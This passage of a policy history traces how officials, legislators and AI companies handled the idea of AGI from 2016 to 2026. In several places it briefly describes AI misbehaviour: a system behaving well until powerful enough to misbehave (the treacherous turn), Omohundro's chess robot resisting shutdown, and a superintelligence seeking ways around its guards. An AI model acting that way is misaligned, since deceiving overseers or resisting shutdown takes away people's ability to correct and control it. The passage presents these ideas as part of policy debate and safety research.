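But some safety problems arise only in very capable systems. Moore's method of testing for each known bad outcome is useful for a program that labels photographs, but it would not catch a system that behaved well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. No product had that problem in 2016, so hardly anyone would have paid for research on it except out of concern about AGI. The council's general advice to study longer-term challenges could include such research, but none of its 23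 recommendations was to set money aside for it.

The recommendation to fund more basic AI research is harder to defend as the right policy in both cases. If AGI is no threat, faster progress is mostly good. Jason Furman, the chairman of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. If AGI is a threat, faster progress leaves less time to make it safe. A government worried about that would want safety research to grow faster than the rest of the field, but the council's recommendation did not distinguish between the two.

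Monitoring milestones takes so little effort that even a sceptical government might do it, if only to keep up with other countries. Its value to a worried government depends on what the milestones are and what happens when someone reaches one. The three milestones suggested in the report would have led to very different warnings. No robot yet does all routine housecleaning as well as a person, so that milestone has not been reached. But large language models now use one general method for translation, programming and conversation, and what they learn from one kind of text helps them with others. An official watching for unified methods or transfer learning would have had reason to raise the alarm years ago.

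The council did not say what the government should do after such an alarm. It also relied on companies to volunteer information, although it recognised that competition might make them more secretive. The question of warning signs was still open in September 2025, when the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, held a forum on it in the US Capitol with the Future of Life Institute. According to the federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), participants discussed what might indicate a shift towards more general and autonomous systems.

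The council's argument is weakest on licensing and limits on development. A licence requirement delays useful products and may drive research abroad. A government might accept these drawbacks if it were worried about the danger, but not if it saw none. Suppose, for illustration, that a licensing scheme cost $10 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The scheme would be worth its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of catastrophe by one in 10,000. Whether it could do that depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is, a question the council hoped officials would not have to decide.

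Licensing was impractical in 2016 because nobody knew what to license. No system was close to General AI, there was no agreed test for it, and even MIRI opposed broad regulation. The council limited its claim to the near to medium term, and for that period it was roughly right about regulation. It was right because AGI seemed far off, so licensing could still make sense if AGI seemed closer.

Waiting also made sense only if the government could act in time once circumstances changed. Suppose it took five years to pass a law, set up an agency and train its inspectors. Waiting would do little harm if the government had fifteen years' warning, but with only three, the agency would be ready two years after AGI arrived. The council recommended monitoring but did not estimate how much warning the government would have or how long it would take to respond.

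Expectations have since changed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes a survey on AI and national security in which the median respondent's best guess for AGI was 2032. A third of respondents expected AI to be operating irreversibly beyond human control within ten years. If the 2032 guess is right, AGI will arrive within the 20 years in which Holdren and Smith thought it very unlikely. Only half of that period has passed, so their judgement could still prove correct. MIRI, which advised against broad regulation in 2016, now wants an international agreement to halt frontier AI development that aims at superintelligence or could lead to it, while allowing narrow applications to continue. Its fundamental worry about AGI has not changed, so its new position is good evidence that the right policy depends on how close people think AGI is.

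### The Senate hearing

On 30 November 2016, seven weeks after the White House report, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, from his office, described the hearing as the first in Congress to focus solely on AI. The subcommittee had invited five witnesses, and the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) lists four who appeared: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Steve Chien of NASA. Horvitz and Moore had spoken at OSTP's workshops.

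According to The Register (2016), the senators pressed the witnesses on how to keep the United States ahead of its competitors. Cruz said that China and other countries were starting to invest in AI and that the United States had to "remain a global leader". Brockman, whose company was founded partly because of the dangers of AGI, asked for more public money for AI research. Route Fifty (2016) reported that he said industry was already doing basic research, but "we cannot do too much of it".

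Concern about China made it harder to win support for caution. The White House had treated other countries' progress mainly as something to monitor, but a senator who feared losing a race to China had less reason to support measures that might slow American companies. Gubrud had described the same pressure in 1997.

### The JASON report to the Pentagon

JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, gave the Pentagon a more sceptical assessment in January 2017. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* describes AGI as a small research area that aims to build machines able to "successfully perform any task that a human might do". Taken literally, this is a higher standard than the White House's, which covers only cognitive tasks. JASON thought AGI was far better known among futurists, science-fiction writers and the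 public than its size or success deserved.

The panel wrote that neural networks had "jolted" the field of AI since 2010, with successes that few had foreseen. But it saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI", as quoted in IT Pro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*. It mentioned Musk's view that AI was our biggest existential threat as an example of public suspicion "not always based on fact". The panel thought such fears came from predictions about AGI and had little to do with the fastest-moving research.

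The panel thought much of the confusion came from the word "autonomy", which has two meanings. An autonomous weapon responds to its sensors by following rules, which may be very complicated. A person is autonomous in a second sense, because they choose their own goals, and the panel expected an AGI to do so too. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the panel wrote that existing weapons were "not even a small step" towards this second kind of autonomy.

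The panel's distinction usefully addresses the fear that machines will develop wills of their own, but not the usual argument that AGI is dangerous. That argument does not require a machine to choose its own final goals. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, resists being switched off even though its designers chose its goal.

The panel advised the Pentagon to keep its investment in AGI "modest" and to spend more on AI that helps people do their jobs. It also warned that deep neural networks were "almost unknowably intricate" and could fail in ways engineers had little experience predicting. Existing methods for checking software might not work on them, which could prevent the Pentagon from using them in lethal systems. The panel dismissed the danger from AGI but still wanted research into making AI reliable, which supports part of the White House's argument.

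The weakest part of the assessment was treating AGI as separate from the areas that were advancing fastest. The most general systems of the following decade came from deep learning, which the panel had told the Pentagon to track and invest in. The panel may have missed the connection partly because of whom it talked to. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* quotes the panel's statement that its briefings were unclassified and "largely from the academic community". DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the largest projects trying to build AGI, were outside academia.

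JASON's advice did not bind the Pentagon, and other advisers were more alarmed. A government-sponsored study for Harvard's Belfer Center found that AI was advancing much faster than expected (The Washington Times, August 2017). The study compared AI's effect on warfare and espionage with that of nuclear weapons and warned that AI could ultimately destroy humanity. In practice, the military concentrated on narrow uses. By April 2018, AI was helping to identify targets faster in operations in Iraq and Syria, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018).

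### The FUTURE of AI Act

In December 2017 a group of senators and representatives from both parties proposed the FUTURE of AI Act, which would have defined AGI in federal law. The bill, which Congress never passed, would also have created a committee to advise the Secretary of Commerce on AI, including its effects on jobs, privacy and competitiveness.

The bill's definition of AGI evidently derives from the one in the White House report. Both describe a notional future system whose apparently intelligent behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's, but the bill requires this across cognitive, emotional and social behaviour rather than the report's full range of cognitive tasks.

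The bill's standard is probably higher than the White House's, although this depends on how much emotional and social behaviour already counts as cognitive. A machine that could do any scientist's or engineer's work but could not comfort a grieving friend might meet the White House definition and fail the bill's. The difference would matter if a law used the definition to decide when safety rules applied, because a machine can be dangerous without emotional or social skills. It mattered little in this bill, which placed no duties on developers.

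Another flaw for legal purposes is that both definitions describe AGI as a "notional future" system. Read literally, they could never apply to an existing machine.

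## How did the UK, the European Parliament and the United Nations respond?

British MPs, members of the European Parliament and some delegates to the United Nations (UN) considered AGI between 2015 and 2017, but none adopted a policy on it. The MPs heard about it mainly from Oxford and Cambridge researchers and gave it one paragraph in a long report. In the European Parliament, a draft resolution warned of a danger to the survival of the human species, but members removed the warning before they voted. The UN delegates attended a briefing that had no power to make decisions.

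### What British MPs heard

People worried about AGI already had some access to the British government. The 2014 annual report of its Chief Scientific Adviser, which was about innovation and risk, included a chapter on existential risks from new technologies. Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord, of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, wrote the chapter as outside advice, and it did not commit the government to anything.

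The Commons Science and Technology Committee, which scrutinises the government's science policy, began its inquiry after the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, which the committee had requested. According to the committee's report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), it received 67 written submissions and questioned 12 witnesses. It asked about jobs and skills, economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues. AGI came up mostly under the last of these.

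Huw Price's submission to the MPs, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, was entirely about the long term and explained what AGI was and why it might matter. Price, a Cambridge philosopher, had co-founded the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees. He borrowed I. J. Good's estimate of what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. Someone had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at £100 billion to the economy, and Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "mega-Keynes". But Good added that the sign was uncertain, meaning that the machine could do enormous harm instead of good.

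Price wanted a permanent body under the Chief Scientific Adviser to monitor the field and keep technologists, academics and officials talking to each other. He did not ask for regulation, and he thought a single decisive intervention was impractical because nobody knew when AGI would come. He said the body had to focus explicitly on the long term, because short-term concerns would otherwise always push long-term ones aside. He also warned against leaving the problem to another decade or generation. Six months later, President Obama said that our children or grandchildren would be able to see general AI coming and deal with it.

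Bostrom's institute and Price's centre sent a joint submission with two allied groups, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. They proposed a commission like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led in the early 1980s on the ethics of in vitro fertilisation. Warnock's inquiry led to a permanent regulator, and many people in Britain regard it as a model for handling a controversial technology.

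Only one of the 12 witnesses, Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, worked at any of these organisations. He appeared on 24 May 2016, after a panel of four people from robotics and mainstream AI research. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) shows that the two panels treated the subject differently.

The committee's chair, Nicola Blackwood, began by quoting Musk's remark about summoning the demon. Nick Jennings, who represented the Royal Society, replied that general AI was "an extremely long way away". The Labour MP Graham Stringer later apologised for asking "the 'Terminator' question", whether AI and robots could get out of control as they do in the film. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, said that drifting into science fiction would distract people from jobs and growth. Jennings said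 that nobody in the room would be troubled by such a thing in their lifetime.

That was a strong claim, because some of the MPs present were in their thirties and could expect to live into the 2060s, past the date by which most surveyed researchers gave AGI an even chance. Jennings was talking about machines escaping control, but the reason he gave was that nobody knew how to build anything like AGI, which suggests that he didn't expect even harmless AGI in that time.

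Philip Nelson, who chaired the body representing Britain's public research funders, said instead that such scenarios would be "headed off right away" if people used the technology well and regulated it properly. But a few minutes earlier he had agreed that checking the behaviour of systems that go on learning was an unsolved scientific problem, and regulators who cannot tell what a system will do have no obvious way to prevent such scenarios.

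Cotton-Barratt told the MPs that the average expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the 2020s. He added that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it. Blackwood then repeated the 10 per cent figure to the next witness without either qualification.

He said it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions and that legislators should not try to write them. But because rules tend to stick once they exist, he advised Parliament to ask whether each new rule would still work if AI became far more capable. The Future of Humanity Institute summarised his evidence as saying that governments should not act on an unstated assumption that AI's abilities have a clear upper limit. For example, a rule that relied on a person checking every decision made by a driverless car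 or medical software might fail once the machine's reasoning was too complicated for anyone to follow.

He also asked for more research on how to verify what advanced systems are doing. When Blackwood asked whether it was too early for that, he replied that it would be for most technologies, because safety research is easier once there is something to test. AI was an exception only because its effects might be so extreme. He thus conceded Andrew Ng's point that early work is inefficient, but argued that it was worth doing anyway.

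### The committee's report and the government's reply

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its report on 12 October 2016, the same day as the White House's. Only one of its 99 numbered paragraphs directly discusses general AI. There the committee wrote that nobody had yet developed it, and that people disagreed about when it might arrive and whether it was possible. The committee then quoted the warning by Hawking and his colleagues against dismissing such machines as science fiction, but did not say whether it agreed.

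The report does mention research on AGI safety elsewhere, but without using that term. In a passage on checking that AI works as intended, the committee mentioned that DeepMind and Oxford academics were developing a "kill switch", a way of training a system so that people could interrupt it repeatedly without it learning to avoid the interruptions. This addresses the problem of Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off. The committee also cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper with the imaginary cleaning robot. An MP could have read both passages as being about ordinary quality control.

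Three members had visited DeepMind in London that June and met two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The committee's note of the visit covers Atari games, Go, an app for detecting kidney injuries, ethics and safety, but does not list AGI as a topic, although the founders had set up the company to build it.

Most of the report is about work, skills and Britain's weak position in robotics. The Oxford Martin School (2016) noted that Oxford research also contributed to this part. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated that 35 per cent of British jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. Tania Mathias, by then the committee's interim chair, introduced the report by saying that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled *Star Wars*, and that for the time being AI machines had narrow and specific roles (Wired-Gov, *Government thinking on AI and robotics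 needs reboot*, 2016).

The committee thought it was too soon to regulate the whole field. Its main proposal on ethics was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would include lawyers, philosophers, social scientists, engineers, companies and members of the public. It would set out principles for AI and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". This was the closest the committee came to a policy on AGI, because it allowed that some kinds of AI might be ones that should not be developed.

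The proposal drew partly on the views of people worried about AGI, who had asked for a permanent body or a Warnock-style commission. But Jennings, who thought general AI was a matter for the distant future, had also recommended the Warnock model, so the committee could support a commission without deciding between them. As a result, the proposal lacked the feature Price had considered essential, a requirement to put the long term first. The commission would examine "recent and potential developments", and its members would have had plenty of more immediate work on bias, privacy and driverless cars. Cotton-Barratt had been relaxed about this. When an MP asked him whether AI needed its own ethics council, he said that the planned council on data ethics was probably enough for now and that the question might need revisiting in a few years.

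Alan Wilson, the Turing Institute's chief executive, wrote to the committee on 21 October offering to lead the creation of the commission, as Tech Monitor reported, but no such commission followed. The government's formal reply came out on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page.

Ministers looked instead to projects already under way at the Royal Society and the British Academy, the national academies for science and for the humanities. When an MP asked whether the White House's recommendations applied to Britain, the business department's answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, only described these projects and did not mention general AI. The Royal Society (2017) welcomed the government's "signal" that it would draw on expert advice about principles and regulation.

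The choice of advisers largely determined whether AGI would be considered. One project was about the governance of data, and the other, on machine learning, covered only the next five to ten years. Almost nobody expected AGI that soon, so neither project had much reason to discuss it. Their recommendations helped to produce the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a new public body that would advise on AI, with data ethics at the centre of its work. The British Academy welcomed the new body after a speech by the prime minister, Theresa May, in January 2018.

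### The UN briefing and the talks on weapons

On 7 October 2015, a few months before the Commons inquiry began, Bostrom and Max Tegmark briefed delegates on AGI at the UN's headquarters in New York. Georgia's mission to the UN organised the event with the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI). Some press reports give the date as 14 October, but the organisers and the Future of Humanity Institute both say the 7th.

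A member state and a UN body arranged the UN meeting as a side event, open to anyone who wanted to attend. The delegates did not vote or negotiate. News stories reported that the UN had discussed the threat from superintelligent machines, which was accurate only in that the discussion took place in the UN's building.

The event's title began with "CBRN National Action Plans" and mentioned AI only at the end. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and the organisers already worked on national plans for such threats. UNICRI helped to run a European Union programme in which countries plan how to prevent and respond to accidents and attacks involving these materials. Georgia took an active part in the programme and hosted one of its regional offices. The delegates therefore heard first about national CBRN plans and then about AI.

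The pairing made some sense. Like a dangerous pathogen, advanced AI has legitimate civilian uses but might spread across borders and cause harm on a vast scale. Officials who plan for nuclear accidents are also used to preparing for events that may never happen. The pairing was practical too, since adding a speaker to an established programme is much easier than persuading UN members to start a new one.

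The comparison is less helpful for deciding what to do. CBRN plans are mostly about materials. Officials list and guard the places that hold them, watch the borders and train emergency crews. In 2015 there was no AGI to guard, and a finished one would be software that anyone with access could copy. Bostrom also feared that a superintelligence would look for ways around the people guarding it, which pathogens and uranium don't do. The CBRN approach is better suited to the danger of criminals or terrorists using AI as a tool.

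UNICRI's later work went mostly in that second direction. It started a programme on AI and robotics, then opened a centre in The Hague to study the field's risks and benefits. The centre became best known for its work on policing, including guidance written with Interpol on responsible use of AI by police and a project on using AI to investigate child sexual abuse. This work is useful and an obvious choice for a crime institute, but it has little to do with AGI.

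The New York briefing was separate from the UN's talks on autonomous weapons, though people often confuse the two. The talks are formal discussions between governments, held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which can restrict or ban particular weapons. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, a year before the open letter that called for a ban.

Richard Moyes appeared before the Commons committee alongside Cotton-Barratt. He ran Article 36, a group that campaigns against weapons that cause unacceptable harm. When Blackwood asked him about AGI, Moyes answered that he had no idea how general intelligence would develop, and that weapons were in many respects "quite a separate issue".

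The weapons debate is about how much a person must decide before a machine uses force. Article 36 calls the necessary amount "meaningful human control", and Moyes illustrated it with three cases:

- A commander picks out one object, and the weapon strikes it. A person is clearly in control.
- The commander names a type of object within a certain area, and the weapon strikes whatever fits. There is still some control, but it is less specific.
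- The weapon carries a long list of target types and searches a large area for a long time. The commander no longer knows where it will strike.

The third case also creates a legal problem, because the laws of war require a commander to judge whether each attack is proportionate. If a weapon moves from town to town destroying vehicles, and the commander counts this as one attack, a single judgement made at the start has to cover places and people the commander knows nothing about.

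None of these weapons needs general intelligence. Britain opposed new rules on them, saying at a meeting of the convention in November 2015 that it was "not convinced of the value of creating additional guidelines or legislation" because existing humanitarian law was sufficient. It also promised that its armed forces would always keep weapons under human control. Article 36 replied that the promise meant little until officials explained what kind of control they meant.

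Cotton-Barratt did see one connection with AGI. He suggested that machines deciding to take human lives might be a "natural bright line" that people should think carefully before crossing, even if crossing it seemed beneficial in the short term. Such a rule would apply however capable the machine was, but it would restrain only armies. The main argument about AGI concerns a machine that a company might build for research or business, and the Geneva talks have no authority over that.

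### The European Parliament's change of wording

The European Parliament came closer than the others to endorsing the argument that AGI is dangerous. Its Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics and AI in 2015, according to *European civil law rules in robotics*, a Parliament study written for the committee. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist and former teacher, was in charge of the committee's text. In Weng's interview *A European perspective on robot law*, she said she was no scientist but was fascinated by new technology.

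The working group's text, the European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*, is dated 31 May 2016. It mostly concerns who should pay when a robot injures someone or damages property. But one of its opening clauses raises the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades. According to the clause, if people have not prepared for this, it could challenge humanity's ability to control its own creation, and perhaps also its ability to control its own destiny and ensure the survival of the species. The clause fairly summarizes the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

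The Legal Affairs Committee sent a revised text, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), to the full Parliament on 27 January 2017. Members adopted the resolution on 16 February by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017). The clause retained only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

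| | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI surpass human intellect? | Possibly | Possibly |
| When? | Within a few decades | In the long term |
| What might follow? | Loss of control, perhaps a danger to human survival | Nothing stated |

Members removed the draft's explanation of why anyone might worry about machines cleverer than people, leaving only the statement that such machines might exist one day. That removal matters more than the change of date from "a few decades" to "the long term". "A few decades" was close to what surveyed researchers expected, so members were not correcting an unusual forecast, and "the long term" does not rule it out.

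This does not prove that most members rejected the argument, because a resolution needs a majority, and wording that many people can accept is likely to be vaguer than wording written by a small group. The adopted text also included a demand that people be able to control intelligent machines at all times, which is strong if taken literally, but no explanation of how to meet it.

Even the draft's warning would have had no direct effect. It was a recital, one of the opening statements that give a parliament's reasons, and none of the draft's requests followed from it. Those requests included a register of advanced robots, a European agency for robotics and AI, a code of ethics for engineers, and compulsory insurance, which can compensate someone hit by a driverless car but does not protect against a danger to the whole species.

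The most famous proposal, legal personality for robots, was also about liability. Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. Companies are legal persons in a similar sense, though nobody thinks they have minds. The proposal attracted far more attention than the clause on superintelligence, and many AI researchers and lawyers objected that it would let manufacturers escape responsibility.

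The European Parliament cannot propose laws itself and can only ask the Commission to do so. The Commission may refuse if it gives reasons, and it did not take up electronic personality.

### How AGI reached officials

British MPs and UN officials learned about AGI from a very small group of people. Bostrom and his colleagues at Oxford, Price's centre at Cambridge and Tegmark's institute in Boston supplied the UN's speakers, the joint submission to MPs and the only witness who argued that AGI deserved attention soon. Some of them had also sent comments to the White House. It is less clear where the European Parliament's clause came from, but these groups had been making the same argument.

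The same names kept appearing partly because few other people worked on the subject. Cotton-Barratt told MPs that he knew of no academic centres for it outside the British ones and their partners. This overlap also made the evidence less independent than it looked. Price's timeline for AGI relied on Müller and Bostrom's survey, which drew on 170 questionnaires and was also cited by the White House. Officials in the two countries could easily have thought that separate experts were confirming each other's dates.

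The sceptics also had a stake in the answer, so the MPs heard from no disinterested witness. Most of the sceptics who appeared before them worked on robots or on particular applications of AI, and some were asking for public money. Buckingham and Nelson both urged the government to invest in a national robotics institute. A frightening public debate would not have helped their case, nor would a calm one have helped the institutes studying existential risk. These interests do not show that anyone was insincere.

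The American, British and European documents were not prepared entirely independently, since the Commons committee cited both the White House's workshops and Delvaux's draft. *Artificial Intelligence and the ‘Good Society’* (Cath, Wachter and colleagues, 2017), which compared the three documents, suggested that they might have been. The Commons committee knew that a committee of the European Parliament was considering a warning about human survival, but it cited the draft only as an example of work on the law and ethics of robots.

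Cath and colleagues thought all three documents dealt adequately with many specific issues but lacked a long-term strategy. They feared that without one, companies would decide for themselves what a good society with AI looked like. Their criticism was about AI in general, but it applies especially to AGI, because almost no organisations had plans for it except the companies trying to build it.

Officials usually attached AGI to something they were already working on. MPs connected it to skills and data, UNICRI to hazardous materials and crime, and the European Parliament to liability for accidents. This gave it a hearing it probably would not have had by itself, but it also meant that when the institutions acted, they went back to their usual work. The White House had at least told a subcommittee to watch for signs that general AI was coming, but neither the British government nor the European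 Parliament gave anyone that job.

There was a reasonable case for doing so little, since no system was close to AGI and Cotton-Barratt had advised against legislating on the long-term questions. But he and Price had asked for inexpensive measures that did not depend on AGI being near, such as research on verification and someone to monitor developments. Price wanted a body devoted to the long term because he thought a general one would neglect it, and the later work of the data ethics centre and of UNICRI suggests that he was right.

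The researchers continued to brief politicians. On 19 July 2017, two informal groups of British parliamentarians held a joint meeting on the question "How do we make AI safe for humans?" The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* lists Martin Rees as chair and Bostrom and Edward Felten among the speakers. Felten, who had helped run the White House's review, was back at Princeton by then because the administration he had worked for had left office in January.

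## What happened to the term once laboratories and investors adopted it?

From 2018, AGI was a commercial term as well as a research goal. OpenAI defined it by economic value, and a contract with Microsoft made valuable rights depend on whether anyone had built it. The two companies tried a definition based on work, a profit test and a panel of experts before replacing the AGI condition with fixed dates in April 2026. Lawmakers mostly avoided the term and relied on computing power and safety tests. Critics argued that AGI was mainly a story that attracted money and discouraged regulation. Their evidence is good on how companies used the term after 2018 but much weaker on where the idea came from.

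### The charter and the first billion

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Investors could easily see what such systems would be worth, though most of the charter is about duties and dangers. OpenAI wrote that its main duty was to humanity, and it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise was loose because OpenAI itself would judge the other project's values and chances.

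The charter also said OpenAI would need a great deal of money. In March 2019 the non-profit set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investment but capped investors' returns. Brockman and Sutskever explained in *The OpenAI Mission* that the company would help raise capital for building safe AGI. In its own announcement the same day, OpenAI warned of machines pursuing goals their operators had specified badly, the problem that Omohundro and MIRI had written about.

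Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. OpenAI (2019) wrote that building a product was the obvious way to pay for its computing but would change its focus, so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. It also described AGI much more ambitiously than in the charter, as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert, like a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach. A machine could outperform people at most paid work and still fall well short of this description. Microsoft (2019) adopted the term too, saying the partnership would "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence".

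### A contract that depended on AGI

The qualification "pre-AGI" mattered because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The 2019 contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge that the contract used the charter's definition of AGI almost word for word. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019 about the clause ending their rights, because people in the industry thought AGI was a fantasy.

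The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft mattered more as OpenAI's models improved and Microsoft built products such as Copilot on them. A 2023 agreement added a financial condition. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes The Information's report that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the work-based definition, so a system would have had to meet both conditions.

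The profit test makes little sense as a measure of intelligence. A narrow program that excelled at placing advertisements might earn $100 billion, while an AGI with several cheap competitors might earn very little. The test is easier to understand as protection for investors. Their returns were capped, and the condition probably meant that OpenAI could not end Microsoft's access to its technology until it had technology that could earn enough to pay them in full. That seemed far away, since OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

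OpenAI still had the sole right to decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration (Fortune, 2025). In October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business, the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, received a stake of about 27 per cent, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

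The panel addressed a conflict of interest. OpenAI was paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until AGI arrived, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. But OpenAI (2025) did not say who would sit on the panel or how its members would recognise AGI, which independent experts disagree about as much as anyone else. The companies also made the answer matter less by letting Microsoft keep using OpenAI's models after AGI.

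| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | None; the licence is non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

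In February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed, and two months later they announced the current terms. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and did not mention AGI. Willison inferred that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported that it was gone. While the clause was in force, Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* had called it almost inevitable that the theoretical debate would become a contractual dispute, but the companies seem to have avoided one by agreeing on dates.

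### The move to "superintelligence"

By then, OpenAI's leaders were using a different word, "superintelligence". In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", but he didn't say which definition he meant. Enlightened Spectator notes that in the same post he said OpenAI was turning its attention to superintelligence, which he described as AI dramatically more capable than AGI. Ilya Sutskever had left OpenAI in 2024 to help found a company called Safe Superintelligence.

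OpenAI's 2018 charter uses "AGI" twelve times. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, used it twice, once to restate the company's mission and once to refer to "other AGI efforts". He wrote more about who would hold power, warning that a handful of companies might control superintelligence. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summed up the change as "Less AGI, more power question". The new principles do not repeat the charter's promise to stop competing. OpenAI says only that it expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

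People may have turned to the word "superintelligence" partly because "AGI" had become ordinary. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven, in a passage reproduced by Mind Matters, calls superintelligence "the hot new flavor", introduced as talk of AGI became commonplace. Campaigners had a different reason. A ban on superintelligence would leave room for useful AI that already exists, which makes it easier to support than a ban on AGI, which many people think has partly arrived. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

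The American government then gave "superintelligence" a third meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead. Taken literally, this makes a machine-learning spam filter a form of super intelligence, which is far from what Bostrom meant. Readers of American documents now have to check whether "superintelligence" refers to a hypothetical machine or to software already in use.

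### How governments use the term

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. Gubrud had introduced the term in 1997 to warn against that kind of race. A more cautious defence law, passed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, whose tasks include studying technologies that could lead to AGI.

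The new vocabulary has come with some supervision. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) reported that a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, would coordinate federal work on AI and keep the United States ahead. Days earlier, executives of the main AI companies had signed a voluntary accord calling for stronger internal controls and reviews of their models. By December the task force had given developers of the most advanced models until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors.

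Laws that place duties on developers generally use criteria other than artificial general intelligence. The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI" models, which must show significant generality and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but need not match people. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced models. All three states' laws cover transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

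Congress has not passed a comparable law, but its members have put forward three serious proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe what each would do:

- **The FRONTIER Act** relies on independent organisations to evaluate advanced models and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, from July, varied its requirements with the size of the developer, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported.
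- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities.

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of these powers depends on a finding that a model is AGI. By contrast, the FUTURE of AI Act of 2017 defined AGI but placed no duties on anyone.

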